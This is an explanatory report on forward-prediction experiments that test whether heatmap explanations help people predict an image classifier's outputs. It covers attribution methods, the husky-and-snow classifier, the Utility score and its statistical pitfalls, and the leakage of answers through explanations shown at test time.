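# Forward-prediction experiments for measuring the usefulness of image-classifier explanations

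## Why predicting a classifier can test an explanation

A forward-prediction experiment tests whether an explanation of a machine-learning model helps people predict the model's output. For an image classifier, people first study some pictures together with the classifier's output for each. Some of them also see an explanation of each output, usually a heatmap over the picture. Everyone then predicts the classifier's output for new pictures. The explanation counts as useful if the people who had it predict better than the people who did not. Researchers also call this task forward simulation, and they call a model simulatable if people can predict its output well.

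### Classifiers and heatmaps

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as breeds of dog. It computes a score for each class, and its output is the class with the highest score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write this as

$$class(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c \in C} S_c(x)$$

where $x$ is the image, $C$ is the set of classes and $S_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$. In a modern classifier the scores come out of a neural network with a very large number of numerical weights. Anyone with access can inspect the weights, but hardly anyone can read a rule off them.

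One response to this is an attribution method, an algorithm that scores each pixel or region of a picture for its contribution to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution for an image $x$ with pixel values $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ as a list of numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the network's output $F(x)$ relative to a neutral reference image, usually a black one. A heatmap, also called a saliency map, sensitivity map or pixel attribution map, displays these numbers as colours over the picture.

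Five attribution methods matter most in the rest of this report. Several use the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as a pixel changes.

- Plain gradient saliency, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranks pixels by how much a tiny change in each would move the class score.
- SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, computes gradient maps for many noisy copies of the picture and averages them.
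- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages each pixel's gradient along a straight path from the black image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel's change in value.
- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the regions that count towards a class.
- Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slides a grey square across the picture and records how the classifier's output changes.

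These methods can disagree about the same picture because they measure different things. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so plain gradient saliency gives the input no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Integrated Gradients gives it a credit of 1, the full rise.

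For a real network, nobody has a ground truth that would settle such disagreements. Raw gradient maps often look like scattered speckle, and Smilkov and colleagues allow that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network works. Without a ground truth, they compared methods by eye and preferred maps that highlighted the object and not the background. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from artefacts of altering the image, so they judged methods by axioms instead. Forward-prediction experiments offer another approach, which is to test whether seeing the maps helps people predict what the classifier will do.

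### Huskies, wolves and snow

The problem with judging maps by eye is easiest to see with a classifier whose makers already know its rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained such a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, later used a similar set of pictures with snow and grass backgrounds.

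A person who has worked out this rule can predict where the classifier will go wrong. If shown a husky on snow, they will answer "wolf" even though they know the animal is a husky.

| Picture | Classifier's output | Guess from the animal | Guess from the background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| Husky on grass | husky | husky | husky |
| Wolf on grass | husky | wolf | husky |
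| Husky on snow | wolf | husky | wolf |

The two ways of guessing come apart only in the lower two rows, where the classifier errs.

Suppose one heatmap of the husky on snow highlights the dog's face and another highlights the snow. The first map misrepresents this classifier, even though it is more visually coherent because it picks out the object. A person who believed it would wrongly predict that the classifier will label the next husky on snow "husky".

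Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students with some machine-learning training ten pictures and the classifier's outputs, without asking them to predict any. The classifier got eight right but labeled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, then answered again after seeing the same pictures with explanations. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Some of that change may come from seeing the pictures a second time. Naming snow as a cue is also a weaker achievement than using it to predict outputs, since the students who mentioned snow before seeing the explanations speculated about other patterns as well.

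LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, alters patches of the picture and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the classifier's output. *LIMEtree* (2020) objects that a snowy patch filled with its own average colour still looks like snow, so the output may hardly change and the map may misjudge how much the snow matters. This objection casts doubt on the map more than on the rule, which was visible in the classifier's outputs on the 60 further photographs.

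### Prediction as evidence of understanding

The case for treating prediction as a sign of understanding starts from simple models. Colin and colleagues argue that people call a linear classifier interpretable because they can form a mental model of it and work out its output for any input. The same standard applies to the husky classifier. Someone who says that it relies on snow, but still expects it to output "husky" for a husky in a snowdrift, has not understood its rule.

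Successful predictions are harder to interpret than failed ones, because people who know nothing about a classifier can still predict it easily if it is usually right. Someone who named the animal in each of the ten pictures above would have matched the classifier on eight. The experiments therefore need a comparison group that sees no explanations.

A second difficulty remains even with a comparison group, because different beliefs about a classifier can yield the same predictions. If one person thinks the classifier responds to snow and another thinks it responds to anything pale in the lower part of the picture, they will make the same prediction for nearly every photograph, but not for one of a husky on a white beach. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would label graphs of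 data over time. Some participants predicted its decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits the researchers' view that an ability such as prediction is evidence of understanding, though no single ability is the whole of it. Prediction accuracy is best read that way here too, as a measure of one thing that people who understand a classifier can do.

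The standard reference for forward simulation is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that researchers judged interpretability by a rule of "you'll know it when you see it", and they wanted evidence instead. They distinguished evaluations in which experts use an explanation in their real work, ordinary people do a simplified task, or a formula is used without human participants. Forward simulation is one of the simplified tasks. It costs less than an experiment with experts such as doctors and can draw on a larger pool of participants, but a good result doesn't establish that the explanation would help a doctor.

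In forward simulation, as they define it, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, "regardless of the true output". The classifier labels the husky on snow a wolf, so the right answer is "wolf", and a participant who writes "husky" is wrong even though the animal is a husky.

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish forward prediction from counterfactual simulation, in which the person receives an explanation, an input and the output, and must say what change to the input would make the model give a different output. For the husky on snow, a good answer is to replace the snow with grass. The counterfactual task tests the person's understanding of the rule more directly, because they must name the feature that matters. It is also harder to score than a forward prediction, which can be marked right or wrong as soon as the participant answers. Many different edits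 might change the output, and to check one of them the experimenter has to make the edited picture and run the classifier on it.

The psychology of explanation provides a further argument. Doshi-Velez and Kim cite the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who described explanations as a currency for exchanging beliefs. Her research belongs to a tradition of studying what explanations are for, and one answer from that tradition is that they help people learn and generalize. A person who hears why one case came out as it did can better judge the next. Colin and colleagues draw on this tradition to justify their test. A good explanation of past outputs should give people a rule they can apply to new pictures.

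This makes the test slightly different from the one in the 2017 definition, where the person sees the explanation together with the input whose output they have to predict. On the generalization view, the person learns from explanations beforehand, during training, and the new picture can appear without one.

### What the experiments take from psychophysics

Researchers often describe these studies as psychophysics, a branch of psychology that Gustav Fechner founded in the nineteenth century to measure how perception depends on physical stimuli. An experimenter might repeatedly play tones of different loudness and record which ones a listener detects. This measures hearing without relying on the listener's opinion of it.

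Forward-prediction studies borrow this way of working. Each participant goes through a series of short trials, which differ only in ways that the experimenter controls. On each trial the participant must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "husky" and "wolf", and the measure is how often the choice is correct. Psychologists call this a forced choice. It gives the score a known floor, since guessing between two equally likely answers yields 50 percent, and it stops cautious people from scoring lower merely because they decline to guess. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "binary forced choice" for something else, a task in which people pick the better of two explanations. That records an opinion.)

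Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, applied psychophysics more literally. They ranked the pixels in photographs of angry and happy faces by their importance to a facial-expression classifier. They did this with three attribution methods, plain gradients, layerwise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation, which all trace an output back through the network. They then showed each face ten times in a row with only the top-ranked pixels visible, starting with 5 percent of the pixels and ending with 60 percent. The steps between were roughly logarithmic, following the Weber–Fechner law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Sixty-two people each labelled 300 such images, and the researchers recorded their accuracy and reaction time.

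The attribution method clearly affected people's accuracy, which was highest with the pixels ranked highest by guided backpropagation, lower with layerwise relevance propagation and lowest with plain gradients. The gap was widest, and reaction times were longest, when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. With more than 45 percent visible, everyone recognized the expressions reliably with all three methods. When Biessmann and Refiano ran the classifier on the same masked images, its accuracy gave no clear ranking of the methods, so a test without people would have missed the difference.

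Participants could also press an "I don't know" button, so this was not a strict forced choice. At the smallest fractions of visible pixels, accuracy dropped to about 20 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Such a low score reflects participants' willingness to guess as well as what they could see.

The larger difference from forward prediction is that Biessmann and Refiano asked people which emotion was in the picture, not what the classifier would output. Their classifier was right on about 59 percent of the angry and happy faces in the dataset, so a person who labelled all of those faces correctly would have agreed with it only about 59 percent of the time. An explanation can even lower one score while raising the other. On images that the classifier got wrong, people who saw the guided-backpropagation pixels tended to give the same wrong answer as the classifier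 more often than people who saw the other versions. Biessmann and Refiano count this as a harmful bias, but a forward-prediction test would have scored those answers as correct.

Forward-prediction studies like those of Colin and colleagues keep the short controlled trials, fixed answers and reliance on performance of Biessmann and Refiano's face experiment. Participants see whole pictures at the test instead of a graded stimulus, and the studies score accuracy but not response time, which Biessmann and Refiano also measured. Forward prediction also tests learning, because it depends on what a person remembers from earlier images and can apply to a new one. The face experiment did not measure learning, since it recorded what a person could make out in the image on the screen.

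## How one experiment runs, from practice trial to score

Colin and colleagues ran their forward-prediction experiments online with 1,150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used three sets of pictures: huskies and wolves, leaves that are hard for non-experts to classify, and two species of fox. The procedure and scoring were the same for all three.

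### What a participant does

Participants consent electronically, then begin a task that takes about five to eight minutes and pays $1.40. Colin and colleagues first give everyone a practice session with pictures of cats, then a quiz on the instructions.

The main part of the experiment has three sessions. In the husky and wolf version, each session starts with five training trials, each showing a photograph and the classifier's output, "husky" or "wolf". Participants in the explanation condition also see a heatmap from one attribution method. Those in the baseline condition see only the photograph and the output. A third group sees a control explanation, an overlay that looks like a heatmap but contains no information about the classifier. Participants stay in the same condition throughout.

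Seven test trials follow. In each, the participant sees a new photograph without a heatmap and predicts whether the classifier will output "husky" or "wolf". They can look back at the last five training examples on the screen, so they have less to remember. Then the next session begins with five more training pictures. By the end, the participant has studied 15 pictures and made 21 predictions.

Colin and colleagues never tell participants the true class of a picture. They argue that true labels serve no purpose in this task and can bias the answers, and they criticize earlier studies for showing them. Hiding the labels may make little difference for huskies and wolves, which many people can recognize anyway, but a leaf's label would give participants information they could not get by looking.

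The researchers limited the task to two classes because more would make it harder to keep track of the classifier's behaviour. They add that any problem with more classes can be reduced to two by asking "this class or some other?" This loses some detail, though, because a person can correctly predict "some other" without knowing which other class the classifier will choose.

In Baer and colleagues' study of graphs, participants predicted the AI's classification on each of 20 training trials before seeing it, so they could immediately check whether their current theory worked. Another 20 trials without feedback formed the test. Colin and colleagues' participants saw the output straight away during training, so they couldn't check a guess in this way. Baer and colleagues used plain prediction accuracy as the outcome and compared four groups whose heatmaps overlapped with the truly relevant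 part of the graph by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent. Colin and colleagues wanted to know how much an explanation adds to seeing the outputs alone, so they instead divided the accuracy of people who had an explanation by the accuracy of people who had none.

### The definition of the score

The formal description treats the classifier, the explanation method and the participant as functions. The classifier $f$ takes a picture $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. The explanation method $\Phi$ takes the classifier and a picture and returns an explanation $\Phi(f, x)$. Colin and colleagues call the participant, $\psi$, a "meta-predictor" because the classifier predicts the class of a picture and the participant predicts the classifier's output.

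What a participant in the explanation condition studies is a set of $K$ examples, each with three components:

$$D = \{(x_i,\ f(x_i),\ \Phi(f, x_i))\}_{i=1}^{K}$$

For the husky on snow, $x_i$ is the photograph, $f(x_i)$ is "wolf" and $\Phi(f, x_i)$ is a heatmap, which should highlight the snow. On a test trial, the participant gives an answer $\psi(x)$ for a new picture $x$, and the answer is correct if $\psi(x) = f(x)$.

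Write $\psi^{(K)}$ for a person who has studied $K$ examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ for a person who has studied the same examples without them. The usefulness of the explanation method after $K$ examples is then

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x))}{P(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x))}$$

where $P$ is a probability over the test pictures. In practice, researchers estimate each probability from the share of a group's test answers that match the classifier.

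The zero in $\psi^{(0)}$ means that the baseline group sees no explanations. This group still sees as many pictures and outputs as the other group and learns from them, so both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction change with $K$.

A Utility-$K$ of 1 means the explanations made no difference to accuracy. A value above 1 means people predicted better with them, and a value below 1 means they predicted worse. Colin and colleagues intend the score to penalize explanations that are faithful but too complex to use, such as a full list of the classifier's weights, as well as those that are easy to grasp but wrong. Readers cannot tell from a low score which fault caused it.

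### Working out Grad-CAM's score

The husky and wolf results for Grad-CAM illustrate the calculation. The first two rows below are from Colin and colleagues, and the third is the second divided by the first.

| | After 5 training pictures | After 10 | After 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in the baseline condition | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Accuracy after training with Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% |
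| Utility-$K$ | 1.39 | 1.29 | 1.34 |

To reduce three values to one, Colin and colleagues define an overall Utility score as the area under the curve of Utility-$K$ against $K$:

$$\text{Utility} = \text{AUC}\big(\{(K_0, \text{Utility-}K_0), \ldots, (K_n, \text{Utility-}K_n)\}\big)$$

Fel kept this definition unchanged in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024). Taken literally, it doesn't produce the published numbers. The usual way to calculate such an area is to join the points with straight lines and measure the region below. For Grad-CAM, the area between $K = 5$ and $K = 15$ is about 13.3. Dividing by the width of the interval gives an average height of 1.33, but the published Utility is 1.34.

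A plain average works better. The mean of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34 is 1.34, which matches the published score. Averaging the accuracies first (82.5 percent with Grad-CAM, 61.6 percent without) and then dividing also gives 1.34. The two calculations rarely differ by enough to matter, but for Integrated Gradients on the same pictures, the mean of the ratios is 1.16 and the ratio of the means is 1.15, which is the published score. Across all 21 Utility scores that Colin and colleagues report, the ratio of the means reproduces 19 and is off by 0.01 on the other two.

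*CRAFT* (2022), which later used the same test, supports this reading. It introduced a method that explains a classifier through concepts, meaning visual patterns that recur across many pictures, and compared it with the attribution methods on the same three sets of pictures. It describes the score as accuracy averaged over the three sessions and then normalized by the baseline accuracy. People who trained with CRAFT's explanations of the husky classifier reached 90.6, 97.3 and 95.5 percent, for a published Utility of 1.53. Again only the ratio of the means fits, since the mean of the ratios would round to 1.54. In practice, then, the Utility score is average accuracy with explanations divided by average accuracy without them, even though the definition refers to an "area".

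Strictly, the relative improvement in accuracy is the Utility score minus 1, although Colin and colleagues describe the score itself as the relative improvement on their software's page. For Grad-CAM, the improvement is 34 percent of the baseline accuracy, or about 21 percentage points.

### Ratios, differences and correction for chance

No group can predict more than 100 percent of the outputs correctly, so the baseline group's accuracy limits how high the ratio can go. In the first husky session, the baseline was 55.7 percent, so Utility-$K$ could not exceed 1/0.557, or about 1.80. In the last leaf session, the baseline was 78.6 percent, which lowered the limit to about 1.27.

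Medical researchers know this problem well because they often divide the share of patients who recover with a treatment by the share who recover without it. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, notes that with a rate of 66 percent in the comparison group, the ratio cannot exceed 1.5. The second husky session had almost the same baseline, 66.2 percent.

This badly distorts comparisons between sets of pictures. Averaged over the sessions, baseline accuracy was 61.6 percent for the huskies and wolves and 75.2 percent for the leaves, so the highest possible Utility scores were about 1.62 and 1.33. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the huskies and wolves, even though people still mispredicted the classifier's output on more than one picture in six. That is slightly higher than any explanation of the leaf classifier could score, even one that let people predict every output.

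One alternative is to subtract instead of dividing. Grad-CAM's advantage over the baseline was 21.9, 19.5 and 21.2 percentage points in the three husky sessions, an average of 20.9. A difference also has a ceiling, since nobody can gain more than 24.8 points on a baseline of 75.2. But it is easier to picture, because 20.9 points means about 21 more correct predictions per hundred.

Another option is to correct for the 50 percent that guessing alone would yield. In an experiment on memory for colours, *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory* uses the standard adjustment for a two-choice task, which moves chance performance to zero and leaves perfect performance at one:

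$$q = 2p - 1$$

Here $p$ is the proportion correct. *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, a study of how neighbouring objects interfere with recognition, gives the general version for a guessing rate $\gamma$:

$$p^* = \frac{p - \gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

With two answers $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the second formula turns into the first.

On this scale, the average husky baseline of 61.6 percent becomes 0.23, and the 82.5 percent accuracy with Grad-CAM becomes 0.65. Dividing the corrected scores gives 2.8, which makes Grad-CAM look far more useful than a Utility of 1.34 does, although both numbers come from the same answers. The corrected ratio is also unstable when the baseline is close to chance, and undefined when it is exactly 50 percent. In the three husky sessions the ratio is 4.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and the first value is so large mainly because the baseline group barely beat guessing.

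Subtracting the corrected scores avoids this, but in a two-choice test it otherwise only doubles the difference in percentage points. The correction is more useful for comparing tests with different numbers of answer choices.

The correction also assumes that people either know the answer or pick at random. According to *The Bouma law*, researchers usually justify it by treating guessing as an independent process. In the husky experiment, many people probably do neither. Someone who has not worked out the classifier's rule can still answer by naming the animal in the picture, and will do worse than chance if the classifier is wrong on most of the test pictures.

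Researchers must also choose whether to count correct answers or errors. Cochrane warns that this choice can substantially change a ratio, though it only changes the sign of a difference. It suggests, as a rule of thumb, counting the less common outcome, which would usually be errors in these experiments. With Grad-CAM, the husky error rate fell from 38.4 to 17.5 percent, a relative reduction of 54 percent.

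The table below applies these measures to three results. The figures are averages over the three sessions.

| Result | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with explanations | Utility | Difference in points | Ratio after chance correction | Cut in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 | 20.9 | 2.8 | 54% |
| Integrated Gradients, huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 71.1% | 1.15 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 25% |
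| SmoothGrad, leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 1.13 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 40% |

The order of the last two rows depends on the measure. Integrated Gradients on the huskies does better on Utility and the corrected ratio, while SmoothGrad on the leaves does slightly better on the difference in points and much better on errors. Norton, Miller and colleagues proved that the ratio, the difference and the odds ratio (which compares the odds of success in the two groups) can rank the same treatments very differently when researchers compare them indirectly, each against its own comparison group.

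The Utility score can be used to rank methods tested on the same set of pictures, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on the huskies. Every method tested on the huskies has the same baseline, so the one with the highest average accuracy also has the highest Utility, the largest difference from the baseline and the fewest errors. The score is a poor basis for saying that explanations helped more with huskies than with leaves. For that comparison, the accuracies themselves are more informative than any single figure derived from them.

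### What three sessions add, and the limits of seven trials

Colin and colleagues tested people after each training session, rather than once after all 15 training trials. The resulting learning curve can show how quickly an explanation helps as well as how much. People who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6 percent of the husky classifier's outputs after only five training pictures, while people who had seen plain gradient saliency maps reached 73.3 percent after 15.

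The overall score can hide such differences. Plain gradient saliency has a Utility of 1.06 on the huskies. So does a method called Gradient × Input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Their curves look nothing alike:

| | After 5 training pictures | After 10 | After 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient saliency, accuracy | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Plain gradient saliency, Utility-$K$ | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.17 |
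| Gradient × Input, accuracy | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Gradient × Input, Utility-$K$ | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The data are too limited to support the conclusion that people need practice to read plain saliency maps, or that Gradient × Input helps them early on but they don't improve further, though both are plausible.

A participant gives seven answers in a session, so only eight scores are possible. Someone who guesses at random will get five or more right about 23 percent of the time, and someone who can predict 80 percent of the outputs will get four or fewer right about 15 percent of the time. A single session therefore provides very little evidence about whether a participant has worked out the rule.

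Averaging over a group makes the scores more reliable. Colin and colleagues aimed for 30 people in each condition, which makes 210 answers per session. The baseline accuracies of 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent match 117, 139 and 132 correct answers. The apparent decline from the second session to the third is therefore a difference of seven answers among 30 people.

If all 210 answers in each group were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for Grad-CAM's Utility-$K$ would be roughly 1.21 to 1.60 in the first session, 1.16 to 1.45 in the second and 1.19 to 1.51 in the third. These ranges overlap so much that the drop from 1.39 to 1.29 is no evidence that the heatmaps became less helpful. The rise for plain gradient saliency, from 0.97 to 1.17, is more convincing, but by the same method, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in ten. The true uncertainty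 is probably greater because each person's seven answers are not independent, since a participant who has noticed the snow will tend to get most of them right.

*The upper limits of risk ratios and recommendations for reporting risk ratios* shows that the usual formula for intervals like these ignores the ratio's upper limit, so an interval can include values that no group could reach. In CRAFT's second husky session, for example, with 210 answers in each group, the interval around the Utility-$K$ of 1.47 would extend to about 1.62, although perfect predictions would have given only 1.51 over the observed baseline.

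Differences between the test pictures also affect the learning curve. Each session tests people on seven new photographs, and if those in the second session are easier, accuracy will rise even if nobody has learned anything. Dividing by the baseline for the same session partly corrects for this, provided that both groups see the same pictures. Utility-$K$ is therefore worth reading alongside the raw accuracies, despite the problems with ratios.

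Pooling the three sessions gives a much more precise estimate. With 630 answers in each group, the same rough calculation puts Grad-CAM's overall Utility between about 1.25 and 1.44, so its advantage on the husky pictures is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The design is better at showing whether an explanation helped overall than when it helped. To measure how Utility changes from session to session, researchers would need more test trials after each session or many more people, and longer sessions would cost more and tire the participants.

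## What participants see during training and during the test

Colin and colleagues remove the heatmaps for the test, but others leave the explanation on the screen while participants predict. The two designs measure different abilities, and an explanation can look very useful in one and useless in the other.

### How a heatmap can give away the answer

The main reason to remove the explanation from test trials is that it may leak the classifier's output, allowing participants to answer correctly without knowing anything about the classifier. As an extreme case, Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method whose maps merely encode the predicted class. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes such a map for a classifier that detects birds. It highlights the upper half of the picture whenever the classifier outputs "bird"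 and the lower half whenever it doesn't. After a few training examples, participants could use these maps to predict every output without learning what makes the classifier output "bird", so they would not know how to predict its output for a picture without a map.

Real heatmaps can leak the classifier's output in a milder way because they depend on it. A Grad-CAM map is drawn for one class, usually the one the classifier has just output. Suppose the maps for "wolf" are bright along the bottom of the picture, where the snow lies, and the maps for "husky" are bright in the middle. A participant could then answer correctly from the position of the bright patch without noticing the snow.

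Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, kept explained examples separate from test items for this reason. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, study text classifiers and use language models in place of human participants. They go further and say researchers should never provide explanations during the test. Before training, they allow a general description of the classifier that lists the concepts that matter most for each class. The description is the same for every test item, so it can't leak the answer to a particular one.

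### The case for leaving the explanation on the screen

Showing the explanation during the test, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, is closer to how people use explanations in practice. A doctor who uses a classifier to read scans can look at a heatmap of the scan in front of her instead of relying on her memory of earlier patients' heatmaps.

A test without explanations measures memory and transfer as well as understanding. Participants may understand every heatmap they see in training and still predict badly, either because they have forgotten the examples or because what they learned doesn't apply to the new pictures. The second problem is worse if the classifier relies on different features in different pictures, because each heatmap could then be right about its own picture without helping participants find a general rule.

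The comparison with practice is limited, however, because the doctor also sees the classifier's output. She needs to judge whether the output is right, not predict it, and a forward-prediction test doesn't measure that judgment, with or without the explanation on the screen.

*InterroLang* (2023) left the explanation in view during the test. Six people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, saw a new piece of text with an explanation and guessed which label a language classifier had given the text. They could look at other kinds of explanation before guessing. The researchers counted an explanation as helpful if the guess was correct. By that standard, the map that encodes "bird" in the upper half of the picture would be as helpful as an explanation can be.

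One compromise is an explanation that shows people where to look but can't reveal the class. The heatmaps of Baer and colleagues, for example, mark a location on a graph but not a class. The equivalent for the husky classifier would be a map that highlights the ground in every picture. A participant would still have to know that snow leads to "wolf" and grass to "husky".

This only works if the highlighted location is unrelated to the output. The bird map doesn't include a class name either, but its highlighted location completely reveals the output. Researchers could check for this problem by showing people the maps without the pictures and testing whether they can learn to predict the outputs.

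### The same people with and without explanations

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested the same people both ways. They mainly wanted to build a computer model of how people reason with explanations, and they used tables of numbers instead of images. Participants predicted how an AI system would classify wines by quality, plots of land by type of forest, or people by income. Each case had five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity, and two possible outputs.

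The researchers compared three groups. The first group saw no explanations. The second saw a bar beside each attribute showing how strongly it supported the AI's output, but not which output that was. These unsigned bars are similar to a heatmap that marks a location but not a class. The third group saw signed bars, which also showed which of the two outputs each attribute favoured.

The 335 participants each worked with one dataset and one kind of explanation, or none, over two sessions. Each session began with ten training trials. In each trial, participants predicted the AI's output from the attributes alone, predicted it again with the explanation if their group had one, and then saw the actual output. The groups with explanations then made 18 predictions with them and 18 without, in two randomly ordered phases with no feedback. The group without explanations made 36 predictions.

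| Explanations in training | Explanations at test | Income | Forest type | Wine quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| Unsigned bars | None | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Unsigned bars | Unsigned bars | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars | None | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Signed bars | Signed bars | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |

The forest results show that the test screen can greatly affect accuracy. Participants predicted 94.7 percent of the outputs correctly when the screen showed signed bars, but the same participants predicted only 56.6 percent without the bars, slightly less than people who had never seen an explanation. Dividing by this last group's accuracy, the baseline, as Colin and colleagues do, gives a Utility of 1.63 with the bars and 0.98 without them.

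The likely reason is that signed bars nearly reveal the output. SHAP, the attribution method for the forest data, divides the AI's output score among the attributes so that their contributions add up to the difference between the score and its average. Participants can therefore add up the bars to work out the likely output without knowing anything about forests or this AI. One participant in a preliminary study chose an answer simply because more of the bars were blue.

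Unsigned bars leaked much less. Showing them during the test gave a statistically significant advantage over the baseline for income, but not for forest type or wine quality. For wine quality, people did slightly better without the bars, though the difference was not significant.

There is less evidence that people retained what they learned from the explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who trained with explanations significantly outperformed the baseline group even when tested without them. According to the tests in their appendix, the difference was significant in only one of six comparisons, unsigned bars for wine quality. The researchers assigned people to no explanation, unsigned bars and signed bars in a ratio of 1 to 4 to 2, which would leave only about 16 people in the baseline group for each dataset, too few to detect a modest benefit reliably.

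Explanations also had some influence on the test without them, because participants who did the phase with explanations first had already seen 18 more explained cases.

### How people used the explanations

To find out how people reached their answers, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 students to think aloud as they made predictions. They identified four strategies:

- **Sensitive-features categorization.** People chose a few attributes that seemed to matter in general, ignored the others, and compared the new case with examples they remembered. Everyone without explanations did this.
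- **Salient-features categorization.** People looked at the attributes with the longest unsigned bars in the current case, then recalled examples with similar values for those attributes.
- **Attribution sum.** People decided which output each attribute favoured and weighed up the total. With signed bars they could read the directions off the screen, but with unsigned bars they had to supply them from memory.
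- **Importance categorization.** People looked for patterns in the unsigned bars and ignored the attribute values. One participant concluded that a wine was type 1 if the bar for vinegar taint was longer than the bar for alcohol.

The researchers write the attribution sum as

$$P(y=1) = \sigma\Big(\zeta \sum_r a_r^{+} y_r\Big)$$

where $a_r^+$ is the length of the bar for attribute $r$, and $y_r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which output the attribute favours. The number $\zeta$ describes how strongly the person responds to the total, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Signed bars supply every $y_r$. Without them, the person has to estimate each $y_r$ from earlier examples, and this is the part that requires knowledge of the AI.

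In the main experiment, Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred each person's strategy by checking which computer model best fitted their answers. About 14 percent of people seemed to answer at random. Among the rest, the attribution-sum model fitted best for everyone who had signed bars on the screen. When the bars disappeared, it still fitted best for only 32 to 65 percent of people, depending on the dataset. The others went back to the strategy of people who had never had an explanation. With unsigned bars on the screen, 22 to 35 percent also used that strategy, which means they ignored the explanation.

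The researchers also simulated participants based on these models. Without explanations at test, accuracy rose with the number of training examples and then levelled off. With signed bars at test, accuracy was high from the start and did not improve with more training. This follows from how the models work, but it suggests a way to detect leakage in human experiments. If people predict as well after one training example as after ten, they are probably reading the answer from the explanation.

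Some of these findings may not apply to images. Each wine in this experiment is a list of five named numbers, but someone looking at a heatmap must first work out what the highlighted patch contains. Bin Rawshan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks this step. Many heatmaps also leave out negative contributions, which the researchers suggest could make them harder to interpret. The results for unsigned bars are therefore probably a better guide to these heatmaps than the results for signed bars.

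Removing the explanations during the test may matter less with images than with numerical data. A participant who has learned from heatmaps that snow affects the classifier's prediction can look for snow in a new photograph, without having to remember how five unfamiliar measurements combine.

### Heatmaps on the screen in image experiments

An earlier image experiment shows that a visible heatmap doesn't always make prediction easier. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used pictures that a classifier had got wrong from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a picture and its true label, were told that an algorithm had misidentified it, and tried to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four were random ImageNet classes.

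Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the picture at once: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb. ExtremalPerturb looks for the part of a picture that best preserves the classifier's output, and its three heatmaps showed the most important 20, 40 and 50 percent of the picture. There was no training phase, so workers had to interpret the heatmaps without first studying examples of the classifier's outputs.

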